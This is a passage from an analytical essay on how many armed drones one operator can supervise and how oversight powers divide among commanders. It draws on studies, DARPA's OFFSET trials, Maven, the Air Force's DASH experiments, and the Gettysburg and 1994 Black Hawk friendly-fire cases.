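Including the waits cut the predicted limit by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% was for the version with the veto, where automation should have removed most of the delays. But more help did not always reduce waiting. Volunteers who received suggestions focused so much on smoothing out future busy periods that they neglected what the drones were doing at the time, and in the harder session they took longer to notice problems than those with the veto.

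With three people per version, the ranking of the four designs is uncertain, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying their numbers elsewhere. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues is more useful, because it fits what Mackworth found about watching for rare events. The experiment is not evidence in favour of vetoes, because Cummings and Mitchell measured how long the drones waited, and a volunteer who let every weapon fire without looking would have caused no delay.

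### Ten seconds for a route, a minute for a strike

Two invented cases show how much the number of drones one person can supervise depends on the decision the operator has to make. In both, a drone can search alone for nine minutes before it needs its operator. In the first, the drone has finished its area, and the operator spends 10 seconds choosing the next one from a map. In the second, the drone has found a vehicle that may be a rocket launcher, and the operator takes a minute to watch the video, check where friendly troops are and look for civilians nearby.

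| | Setting a route | Approving a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 540 seconds | 540 seconds |
| Interaction time | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Fan-out with no waiting | 55 | 10 |
| Fan-out if each drone waits for one other | 28 | 5.5 |
| Fan-out if each problem also goes unnoticed for four minutes | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The same operator can handle 55 drones when setting routes and 10 of the same drones when approving strikes. Nobody could keep up either pace for long. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did markedly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, which gives some support to the 70% figure in the staffing calculation. At 70%, the limits without any waiting fall to 38 and 7 drones.

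In the bottom row, where problems go unnoticed for four minutes, the difference between the two jobs almost disappears because noticing takes much longer than deciding. A good alarm would then help more than a quicker operator. This delay matters mainly for operators on the loop, who receive no request for approval, and for problems that the drone can't detect itself.

A minute may also be too short, because an operator who switches between drones first has to catch up on the new drone's situation. Cummings and Mitchell treat this time as distinct but couldn't separate it from the rest of the interaction. If catching up adds a minute to each strike decision, fan-out is 5.5 with no waiting and about 3 if each drone also waits while the operator handles one other.

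If engineers halve the time for a strike decision from 60 seconds to 30, fan-out rises from 10 to 19. Olsen and Goodrich advise designers who want one person to control more robots to concentrate on reducing interaction effort. That advice is sound for routes, but in a strike decision the 30 seconds saved might be time the operator used to spend searching for the right map or doubting whether the vehicle was a launcher, and fan-out rises by the same amount in either case.

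### One command for a whole group

So far the operator has dealt with machines one at a time. The operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of machines if they work independently, but it can grow faster if they have to coordinate. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two vehicles pushing the corners of a box, where the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight.

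With a play, the operator avoids this by giving one command to a group. The operator picks a manoeuvre from a prepared list, adjusts it a little and leaves the software to work out what each machine should do. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, a computer scientist who studied such operators, compares the operator to an American football quarterback.

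Taranta and colleagues built a three-layer system at the defence company Northrop Grumman. The top layer consists of tactics, such as surrounding a building. The software breaks each tactic into simpler actions for individual robots, called "primitives", and algorithms turn those into movements. An operator can therefore have every exit of a building watched without choosing a drone for each door.

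An operator who assigns plays to whole groups can supervise more machines without giving more commands. Suppose 100 drones work in four groups, and each group needs a new play every ten minutes. If choosing a play takes 30 seconds, the operator is busy for two minutes in every ten. Doubling the size of each group adds no commands, so the operator is just as busy with 200 drones.

Plays let one person move a very large group of drones, but a larger group still finds more targets for that person to judge. If each of the 100 drones finds one possible target an hour and each target should get a minute's thought, the operator has 100 minutes of decisions to make every hour. The operator can keep up only by judging targets more quickly, judging them in batches or leaving some of them to the software.

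The operator also sees less of each individual machine. A display for a large group might show a shaded area for the ground already searched and a marker for each possible target, but not which drone made an identification, how clear its view was, or whether a second drone saw the same person and failed to recognise a weapon. Researchers have found that such summaries can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to inspect single robots, for example to diagnose a fault. The more detail a display hides, the more the operator depends on the software to flag the cases in which that detail matters.

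A small experiment by Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024), *From One to Many*, indicates that watching many robots takes effort even when the operator has only one command to give. The researchers asked 18 people to keep small wheeled robots inside an arena about two metres wide, using a single button that made all the moving robots turn at once. Each trial lasted up to five minutes, with between 1 and 15 robots moving. People generally found the task harder and felt more agitated when more robots were moving. They had to watch the edges of the arena, so an operator who could safely ignore individual robots might not feel the same strain.

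### OFFSET and the commanders' workload

Plays have been tested in large field trials. In work that Timothy Chung and colleagues published in 2016, two people controlled 50 drones. Chung then managed OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that tested mixed groups of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on military training grounds. Taranta and colleagues report that one person used their system to control 174 real machines, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, at the final exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee.

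The number of machines one person could supervise depended on the network as well as the operator. Northrop Grumman's robots relayed messages for one another. A rival OFFSET system sent all messages through central access points, so robots that lost their connection among the buildings couldn't communicate with their neighbours, which increased the risk of collisions.

Adams worked with the rival team and measured how the job affected its commanders. Every ten minutes, each commander reported their workload, stress and fatigue. At the final exercise, where the swarm had more than 100 vehicles, the commanders also wore sensors. An algorithm used the readings to estimate their workload, overall and for separate senses such as sight and hearing. The estimates often crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time, according to Oregon State University. The commanders still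 completed their missions, often in difficult heat and wind.

The sensors improved on asking people, because a report every ten minutes can easily miss a three-minute overload. The trials also had real robots, weather and radio problems, which the simulation in the 2008 experiment lacked. The trials are good evidence that a trained person can direct more than 100 machines around a town. But there were few commanders, they knew the system well, and the "attacks" were part of an exercise. Adams presents the result mainly as encouragement for delivery drones, firefighting and disaster response.

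The minutes when a commander is overloaded deserve more attention than the average workload. If 100 drones produced 100 possible targets an hour, as in the invented example, a three-minute overload would affect about five decisions. Overload is likely to come when several drones find something at once, and those five decisions would probably get less thought than the others. A commander could make those decisions badly and still complete the mission.

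### When the swarm changes size

Battlefield groups change size as drones crash, run out of power or move to another task, and as reinforcements arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments on how such changes affect the person watching.

The researchers recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a screen. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and then rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 16 people, the number of drones ranged from 4 to 20 and changed by no more than two between clips. In the second, with 18 people, it ranged from 8 to 24 and could jump by as many as 16.

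Small changes in group size had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. After a small decrease, people tended to report a higher workload than when the previous clip had shown a group of the same size. After a small increase, they reported the same workload or a lower one. Some of the strain of watching a larger group seems to persist after the group shrinks, while gradual growth seems to give people time to adapt.

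When the number changed by eight or more, the lingering workload disappeared. People were less accurate after a large increase than when the number had stayed the same, and slightly more accurate after a large decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change acts as a shock that makes people start afresh. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful or disorienting.

The study is a limited guide to war because a seven-second clip gives no time for boredom or fatigue, the participants were members of the public, and software could easily report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Still, the experiment gives a reason to distrust a single figure for fan-out, since an operator who copes with a steady group of 24 drones may miss things when a group of 8 suddenly becomes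 24. This matters most at a handover, when one operator takes control of another's machines.

### Where practice stands

Armed forces have so far used much smaller groups in combat than DARPA used in its exercises. Ukrainian units fly small swarms, and a US test with live munitions involved three drones. China claims that a single command vehicle can control 96 drones, but no independent observer has verified this. Even if true, the claim doesn't show how many drones one person can supervise, because a vehicle can hold several operators.

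The Pentagon is trying to make larger groups practical with its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. In January 2026 it invited companies to compete for up to $100 million in awards. The software should accept orders by voice, text or touch and turn them into instructions for machines from different makers, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group helped launch the contest, wanted commanders to express their intended effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, without clicking through menus.

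Plain-language orders extend the idea of plays. People can test a list of plays before a battle, but a spoken order can be new each time, and the software has to interpret it. "Keep them away from the bridge" could mean watching the road, blocking it or attacking whoever uses it. Donovan said the human must be someone who "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". This is a demanding standard for one person with a large mixed fleet, and it is in tension with his other aim of acting faster.

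The competition has rounds of increasing difficulty, and companies that fail a round drop out. Evaluators test the entries live and consider whether they reduce the operator's workload and work with many kinds of vehicle, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The Pentagon said on 19 November 2026 that it was also evaluating the operator's ability to understand the systems. It will publish the results only when the competition ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). So there is no public evidence yet of how many vehicles an operator can direct with this software, or how well operators understand what the vehicles are doing.

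Responsibility for the programme has since moved. A new office for uncrewed systems, which reports to the deputy defence secretary, took over both the Defense Innovation Unit and Donovan's former group in mid-2026, according to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). One of the programme's public advocates is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps lead Project Agincourt, the interim effort to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command. He said in the November statement that the orchestrator puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations".

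A person can be at the centre of a mission and still make only one decision. NextGenDefense describes a promotional video for a similar product, Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator. In the video, the software confirms a person's orders and sends ground vehicles to hidden positions. Drones take off from them, search for the target and share what they find. One drone then attacks while another watches and produces a report. The only visible human decision comes at the start, before the drones have located anything. The video is a company's demonstration and doesn't establish how an army would use the product, but a very high fan-out is easiest to achieve in this kind of mission.

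### A completed mission and a judged strike

None of this evidence shows that a person directing a large group of machines has judged each use of force. The OFFSET commanders completed their missions, but they may have succeeded because the software chose well, the targets were easy or the commanders were attentive.

Commanders have long ordered artillery barrages without considering each shell, and choosing a play may be a similar decision. The comparison is fair when the officer knows what is at the target and the weapons only deliver the attack. It is weaker when the machines find the targets after the order. An operator who sends 30 drones to attack rocket launchers in a valley has made a judgement about launchers and the valley, but not about the truck that a drone finds beside a school twenty minutes later.

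Limits set beforehand, as Santoro proposes, could forbid attacks near schools. They would make a high fan-out more defensible, but control would then come from the limits, and it would be misleading to describe the operator's presence as the safeguard.

A better trial would include targets that the operator should reject, such as an ambulance that the software has labelled as a launcher. Researchers could count how many of these the operator rejects, and record what the operator looked at before each approval and for how long. They could then add drones until the operator began to miss some of these targets. The number of drones at that point would be the operator's fan-out for judgement, which might be much lower than the number the same person can move around a town.

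The formula calculates how many drones operators can handle from how quickly they approve strikes. Commanders could also use it in reverse, first deciding how long each strike decision should take and then calculating how many people are needed. At one minute per decision, the 100 drones in the earlier example produce 100 minutes of decisions an hour. If approvers are busy 70% of the time, that takes three of them, in addition to the operator who chooses the plays. One person still directs the swarm's movements, but four people now oversee it, and somebody has to decide what happens when an approver refuses a target that the operator's play depends on.

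## Dividing authority among operators and commanders in one force

Moving a machine and attacking with it are separate powers, and two people can hold them without either being the other's superior. If an approver refuses a target that a swarm's operator expected to attack, the refusal must stand, because approval serves no purpose if the operator can override it. The operator can still send the drones somewhere else.

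"Oversight" covers at least five powers of this kind. They are easiest to tell apart within one country's forces in a single operation, where everyone ultimately answers to the same commander and nobody has a reason to keep secrets from the others.

### Five powers

Tasking a system means choosing where it goes and what it looks for. Approving an attack means giving the permission it needs to go ahead, while vetoing one means blocking an attack that would otherwise go ahead. Stopping an attack means ending it once it is under way. The fifth power is changing the machine's limits, such as the area it may fly in, the kinds of object it may attack, or the confidence level its software must reach before it marks a shape.

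Suppose the strike in the valley now involves three US units. An Air Force squadron owns the surveillance drone, an Army targeting cell runs the AI tool that marks and ranks possible targets, and an artillery battery owns the loitering munition. A brigade has tactical control of the drone and the battery for the day. Here is one plausible division of the powers.

| Power | Who holds it | If that person does nothing |
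|---|---|---|
| Task the drone | Brigade operations staff | The drone continues with its last order |
| Approve the strike | Brigade commander | No strike |
| Veto the strike | Joint headquarters, which sees the brigade's plans | The strike goes ahead |
| Stop the strike | Weapon operator in the battery | The munition hits |
| Change the AI tool's limits | Head of the targeting cell | The old settings stay |

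The last column shows why confusing these powers is risky. An attack goes ahead if someone with a veto stays silent, but not if an approver does. A legal adviser in a US headquarters normally has neither power, because she advises and the commander decides. But if she thinks he is waiting for her opinion, and he takes her silence as agreement, the strike goes ahead without the legal check they both assume is in place. The airspace controller is an approver, despite seeming to hold a veto, because the munition can't launch until the controller has cleared a corridor for it.

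A table like this also leaves out informal powers. The squadron has no formal say over the strike, but it can recall its drone to refuel, and the brigade then loses sight of the launcher. The targeting cell has no formal say either, but if it raises the confidence setting, the launcher may never appear on anyone's screen, and the brigade commander then has no chance to approve or refuse the strike.

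It is harder to tell who holds the fifth power when software learns from the people who use it. An analyst who corrects a wrong label may also change what the tool marks for everyone else. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and an Army battle lab, points out that most methods of this kind either learn from one person or treat feedback from several people as if it came from one. It lists learning from people who contradict each other as an unsolved problem. Existing methods also take feedback at only one level of a hierarchy, so they cannot give a general's correction more weight than a corporal's, or give the corporal's more weight when the corporal is the one who has seen the target.

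A common proposal is to let anyone stop an attack but only one person approve it. This is sensible when delay does little harm, but more sound strikes will be blocked by mistake as more people gain the power to stop them. If five people can each block a strike, and each independently blocks 1 sound strike in 20 by mistake, the force loses 23% of its sound strikes. For a ship under missile attack, wrongly holding fire can be as deadly as wrongly firing. The force also needs a rule for who can restart an attack after someone has stopped it. If the weapon operator can restart it alone, the stop is only a pause, so the decision should go back to the approver.

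### Handing over a drone

Powers also move from person to person during an operation. The most detailed public scheme for handovers between operators or units is STANAG 4586, a standard for drone control stations. A draft of its third edition from NATO defines five levels of control. (The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists a later edition, from 2017.)

At Level 1, a control station receives the drone's pictures second-hand, and at Level 2 it receives them directly from the drone. At Level 3 the station can control the payload, at Level 4 it can control the flight except for launch and recovery, and at Level 5 it can control launch and recovery. A station at Levels 3 to 5 may instead have permission only to monitor.

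*Interoperability Levels*, a slide in the Federation of American Scientists archive, shows an earlier scheme in which the upper levels were cumulative, so whoever flew the drone also controlled its camera. The draft makes these levels independent, so the squadron can fly the drone while the brigade points the camera and a third unit at the airfield lands it. The draft also counts both sensors and weapons as payload. "You have Level 3" could therefore mean control of the camera or of a missile, and a safe handover must specify which one.

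These levels describe a station's control over the drone, which is mostly the power to task it and stop it. They don't determine who may approve an attack. A unit could have Level 3 control of a missile and be able to launch it, but have no authority to do so. The draft leaves others to decide how forces will share drones and how skilled the operators must be, and it warns that compliance alone does not achieve full interoperability.

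A handover of the camera in the valley might go like this:

1. The commander with authority over the drone orders the transfer and specifies the payload, the start time and how long the brigade will keep it.
2. The brigade's station connects to the drone in monitor mode, so its operator sees the same video as the squadron's crew.
3. The two operators talk. The squadron's operator explains what the camera is following, how much fuel is left, what limits apply and what the drone will do if it loses its link.
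4. The brigade's station sends an authorisation request, and the software that connects the station to the drone sends back a response. The draft has a standard message for each.
5. The brigade's operator says "I have control" and moves the camera slightly to prove it. The squadron's operator sees the picture move and confirms.
6. The squadron's operator keeps monitoring for a few minutes in case the brigade needs to hand the camera back.

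Pilots in two-seat crewed aircraft use a spoken exchange much like the fifth step, because operators' beliefs about who has control can differ from the software's record. If both operators think they have control, they may send contradictory commands. A well-designed system accepts commands from only one of them, but the other may not notice for some time that their commands have no effect. Sailors on the destroyer *John S. McCain* similarly lost track of which station had control of the steering.

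If neither operator thinks they have control, the drone keeps following its last order. The draft requires operators to choose an emergency plan, such as a route home, before the flight in case of failures like a lost link. But in this case the link still works, so the drone detects no failure and never starts the plan.

Even a handover that both people understand can go wrong if the settings don't match. In April 2006, a pilot was remotely flying a Predator B, which had no AI, for US Customs and Border Protection when his console froze. He transferred control to the console beside it without first matching the levers. A lever on the second console was in the position that cuts off the fuel, so the engine stopped and the aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona. No one was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the pilot's failure to follow the checklist. An autonomous system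 has more settings to match, including search areas, target types and confidence thresholds, and most are less visible than a lever.

A handover can also make it unclear what has been approved. Suppose the brigade commander has approved a strike on the launcher, and control of the circling munition then passes to another battery. The new operator needs to know whether the approval still applies and whether it covers the truck that has since parked next to the launcher. The safest rule is that an approval lapses at handover unless the approver renews it, but this causes delays when handovers are frequent.

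Mixed fleets are further behind. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB says the lack of an agreed NATO standard for controlling uncrewed systems across land, sea and air is a major gap. It describes the INTERACT project, which is working on such a standard, including controlled handover between stations.

### Maven in a targeting cell

The Maven Smart System can put several of the five powers on one screen. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box, and a person checks the label. The user turns the mark into a formal detection, which enters a workflow. The software then proposes aircraft or weapons for the strike and compares them by distance, fuel and time to the target. The user picks one, can order the strike and watches the result on video, according to CSIS. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

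DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this in March 2026 and described the step from mark to detection as "left click, right click, left click". People used to do the same work across eight or nine systems, moving each detection between them by hand.

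The old way was slow and surely introduced copying errors, but it also meant that several people handled each target, and any of them might have noticed that something was wrong. Annett and Giordano call this kind of delay "friction" and argue that it used to force people to pause and reflect. They are right that speed removes accidental checks, but nobody can rely on an accidental check. A single system can do better if it records who looked at a target, what they looked at and what they concluded. Without that record, the next person can't tell whether an analyst studied a target for ten minutes or clicked through it in two seconds.

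The officials who can change Maven's limits are far removed from the people who use it. From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, the Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for licences and ran the text functions, and the office of the under secretary for intelligence had other duties. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the digital and AI office to take over the system's oversight and administration from the agency. He promised "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management" in his memo.

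Those lines establish who answers for a bad model, which is an improvement on three offices sharing the job, but not who answers for a bad strike that the model suggested. The US military uses Maven in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and NATO has adopted it too, so a change by one office could affect the targets that officers see in all eleven commands. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop may well hold for the first four powers, but a commander in the field has little control over the fifth.

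### Six thousand plans in an hour

In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), held in Las Vegas in 2025, the US Air Force tested software that writes plans as well as finding targets. The participants included air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets. MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) carries the first-round announcement, in which an Air Force colonel said that machine support could cut decision time dramatically.

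A team from the Air Force's main battle-management programme led the second round that summer, with partners that included the 711th Human Performance Wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory (Henley, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). The U.S. Air Force reports that the wing measured the operators' performance and workload and how the teams worked together.

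AI software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as human-only teams, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. After two weeks of development, their error rates were about the same as people's. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said correcting a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

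In the third round, in September 2025, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best program scored 97%, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

All of these numbers come from the service that ran the experiments and wants the technology. The third round's headline comparison sets the best program against typical human performance, which makes the software look better. The jump from 70% to 97% doesn't measure progress, because the tasks differed between rounds. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* points to another weakness, which is that the software can produce false outputs that look sound. Still, the gap in speed is too large to be an artefact of the comparison.

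For the division of authority, the number of options matters more than their quality. The programs produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem. At 70% validity, about 90 of those 300 would be flawed, and a commander who gave each one ten seconds would need 50 minutes for a single problem, so nobody will read them all. DefenseScoop reports that the programs ranked their suggestions by the commander's intent. In practice, then, the commander chooses from the top few. He still approves the plan, but whoever wrote the ranking has decided which plans he considers. A useful next experiment would give the battle managers some problems where the top-ranked plan is wrong and count how often someone on the team objects.

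### Each assumes that another has checked

Someone in a team may fail to object because they expect a colleague to do it. The more people share a duty, the less each feels bound to act on it, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then played them the sounds of another participant having a seizure. Of the students who believed that only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others could hear it too.

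Soldiers have assigned duties, unlike bystanders in an emergency, so a closer test is a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. It compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight task with automated aids. The crews did not do measurably better than the individuals at catching problems that the automation had failed to report, or at rejecting its advice when other instruments contradicted it.

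A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a careful checker misses 1 wrong target in 10. Three careful checkers who work independently will all miss the same one only 1 time in 1,000. But if each trusts the others and examines only half of the targets properly, each misses 55% of the wrong ones, and about 17% get past all three. The commander would be safer with one careful checker, who misses 10%. If all three also rely on the same yellow box, their mistakes will coincide more often and even more wrong targets will get past them.

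The natural remedy is to give each check to a named person. The analyst is responsible for the identification, the legal adviser for the legal advice and the controller for the airspace. Nobody can then claim to have assumed that someone else was checking. But people with a narrow duty may keep quiet about a problem that belongs to a colleague. The remedy also works only for checks that somebody thought of beforehand. In the three-unit example, nobody is assigned to check whether the targeting cell changed its settings that morning.

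### What the law asks of a commander

Military law has long addressed diffuse responsibility through the doctrine of command responsibility, under which commanders can be criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets three conditions for liability. The commander must have had effective control of the forces and must have known, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing crimes or were about to. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them to the proper authorities.

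The United States has not joined the court, but it accepts the doctrine and applied it severely in its best-known case. In 1945 a US military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although his lawyers argued that American attacks had cut his communications with those troops. The Supreme Court let the sentence stand. Modern courts take more account of what a commander was able to do. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in a neighbouring country, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on a distant commander.

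The doctrine of command responsibility fits AI-driven strikes poorly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one. If the analyst, the adviser and the operator each made an honest mistake, they probably haven't committed a crime either, in which case the commander isn't liable under this doctrine.

Other rules cover part of the gap. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, but it does not divide that duty among them. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. US military law can also punish neglect of duty when nobody has committed a war crime.

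A clear division of powers makes it easier to prove who had control and what they should have known. But the law requires commanders to take only the measures within their power, so the more finely a force divides powers, the less the law can require of each person. A brigade commander who can't see or change the AI tool's settings has a good defence when those settings cause a bad strike. The head of the targeting cell has one too, because the cell didn't approve the strike. The force could close this gap by requiring whoever changes a limit to notify everyone who approves strikes relying on that limit. A commander who ignores that notice can no longer claim not to have known.

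### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea. The ship and both jets were crewed, and the automation involved was the Aegis weapon system, which is decades older than current AI tools.

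*Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable. The formal division of authority was clear. The *Gettysburg* was the air defence commander for the whole carrier group, and its captain decided when to fire. The problem was with what he and his team knew.

The ship's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had just fired at the group. IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange, should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. But the ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing out-of-date information, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out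 many times in the preceding days and hours. Task & Purpose adds that the equipment friendly forces use to report their exact location and identity was also faulty.

Other sources of information were also weak. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having problems too. The carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. The *Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes.

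Several people had the power to stop the attack, or at least to try. Some called for a ceasefire, but their calls were unheard or ignored. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but Seck writes that by the time commanders saw the danger it was too late to use it. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so a power to stop the attack that took two minutes to use would have been useless, whoever held it.

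The investigators also found diffuse responsibility, though they used a Navy term for it. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague, even a senior one, is about to make a mistake. According to Breaking Defense (2025), people throughout the chain of command missed warning signs or kept their concerns to themselves, and relied too heavily on the ship's technology.

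The investigation blamed the captain most, calling his decision imprudent, but also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the incident. The clear division of powers made it easy to identify who had decided, but it didn't help him learn that his IFF was broken. Repairing the fault wasn't his responsibility either, because similar IFF software problems affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. It says that it disciplined those involved but withholds their names and punishments, so outsiders can't judge whether the consequences matched the responsibilities.

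Better AI decision support might have detected that the two supposed missiles were following the landing route of two expected jets. It might also have used the same faulty IFF data to label them hostile with more confidence.

### The Black Hawks, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. All four aircraft had crews, and no AI was involved. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same US-led task force, which was protecting the Kurds. A US radar plane, an AWACS, was overhead to control the aircraft and warn them about each other. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, studied the case in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000).

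Someone was responsible for each safeguard. The F-15 pilots checked the helicopters' IFF twice. One check failed because the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone. Their crews apparently didn't know there was a separate code for flights inside it. The other check briefly got a friendly reply and then nothing. The pilots then flew past to identify the helicopters by sight and mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-built Hinds, which Iraq used. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the leader took it as confirmation and fired.

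On the AWACS, one controller was responsible for aircraft on their way to the zone and another for aircraft inside it. When the Black Hawks crossed the boundary, they stayed on the first controller's radio frequency, and nobody handed them over to the second. The fighters talked to the second controller, who did not warn them that the contacts might be friendly. A more senior officer on board could have intervened but did not.

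Snook attributes the shootdown to what he calls practical drift, in which each unit gradually adapted the official rules to its daily work, rather than to one person's failure. The Army crews and the controllers each had habits that made sense to them. These adaptations did no harm until a morning when safety depended on every unit following the written rules, and each unit assumed that the others were following them.

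The pilots deserve more blame than this suggests, since one more careful pass would have saved 26 lives. But the division of duties still failed as a safeguard, because it was supposed to catch a pilot's mistake. It also did little for accountability. The only person court-martialled was the AWACS officer who supervised the controllers, and the court acquitted him.

The two accidents suggest different fixes. The captain of the *Gettysburg* had clear authority but bad information, so a better chart of responsibilities would have changed little. In Iraq, the weak point was the boundary between two controllers. A spoken handover, with one controller saying "they are yours" and the other accepting, might have been enough to prevent the accident. The Black Hawks' symbols had appeared on the AWACS crew's screens that morning. Nobody was hiding the helicopters from the fighter pilots, and everyone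 who needed the information was allowed to have it.

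## Secrecy and clearances: when overseers may not see the same information

Overseers from different countries, unlike the American aircrews and controllers over Iraq, often face secrecy rules that limit what they may tell each other. Two of them can lawfully receive different versions of the same alert, and the one given less information may still have a duty to approve or veto the attack.

### Levels, compartments and release markings

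Whether a person may see a piece of information depends on their clearance, their job and their nationality. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defined the three main levels of secrecy in the United States by the harm that disclosure could cause to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A clearance makes its holder eligible to see information up to one of these levels, but the holder must also have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information, so a colonel with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no right to read about the valley.

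Agencies add compartments for their most sensitive sources. Each compartment has a list of people the agency has formally admitted, and a high clearance alone doesn't put anyone on the list. Two analysts at neighbouring desks can both hold Top Secret clearances and still be unable to discuss their work with each other.

Other markings govern releasability, or whether a particular foreign country or organisation may have the information. NOFORN means no release to foreign nationals. "REL TO" introduces a list of countries that may receive it. Under originator control, a recipient must ask the agency that produced the information before passing it on. NATO has four classification levels of its own, and each of its 32 members also has a national system.

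Under a US intelligence directive, agencies are to share information with foreign governments when this is lawful and clearly in the national interest, and to keep restrictive markings to a minimum. But *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) found that busy analysts choose NOFORN because officials risk punishment for releasing something by mistake but risk nothing by overusing the marking. One foreign officer told Byman that information from the officer's own service had later been marked NOFORN.

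Byman conducted more than 35 interviews, all anonymous and mostly about problems, so they can't show how common these failures are. The great majority of his interviewees valued the sharing that does take place.

### What AI adds

Anything people produce from classified sources takes the highest classification level among them and keeps all their restrictions on sharing. If the radar data may go to Britain and France and the drone video to Britain and Poland, a report that uses both may go only to Britain. If an analyst adds one NOFORN source, the report can't go to any ally.

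A person writing a report uses a handful of sources and can leave out one that an ally may not see. A fusion model, which combines data from many sensors and reports, may draw on dozens, and it can be hard to tell which of them affected the result. Suppose an ally may see 90% of the sources and the restrictions fall at random. An output that uses 5 sources has a 59% chance of being releasable to that ally, and one that uses 20 has a 12% chance. In reality, restrictions cluster in certain kinds of source, so the chance would fall less steeply. But a model that draws on more sources will still tend to produce outputs that fewer people may see.

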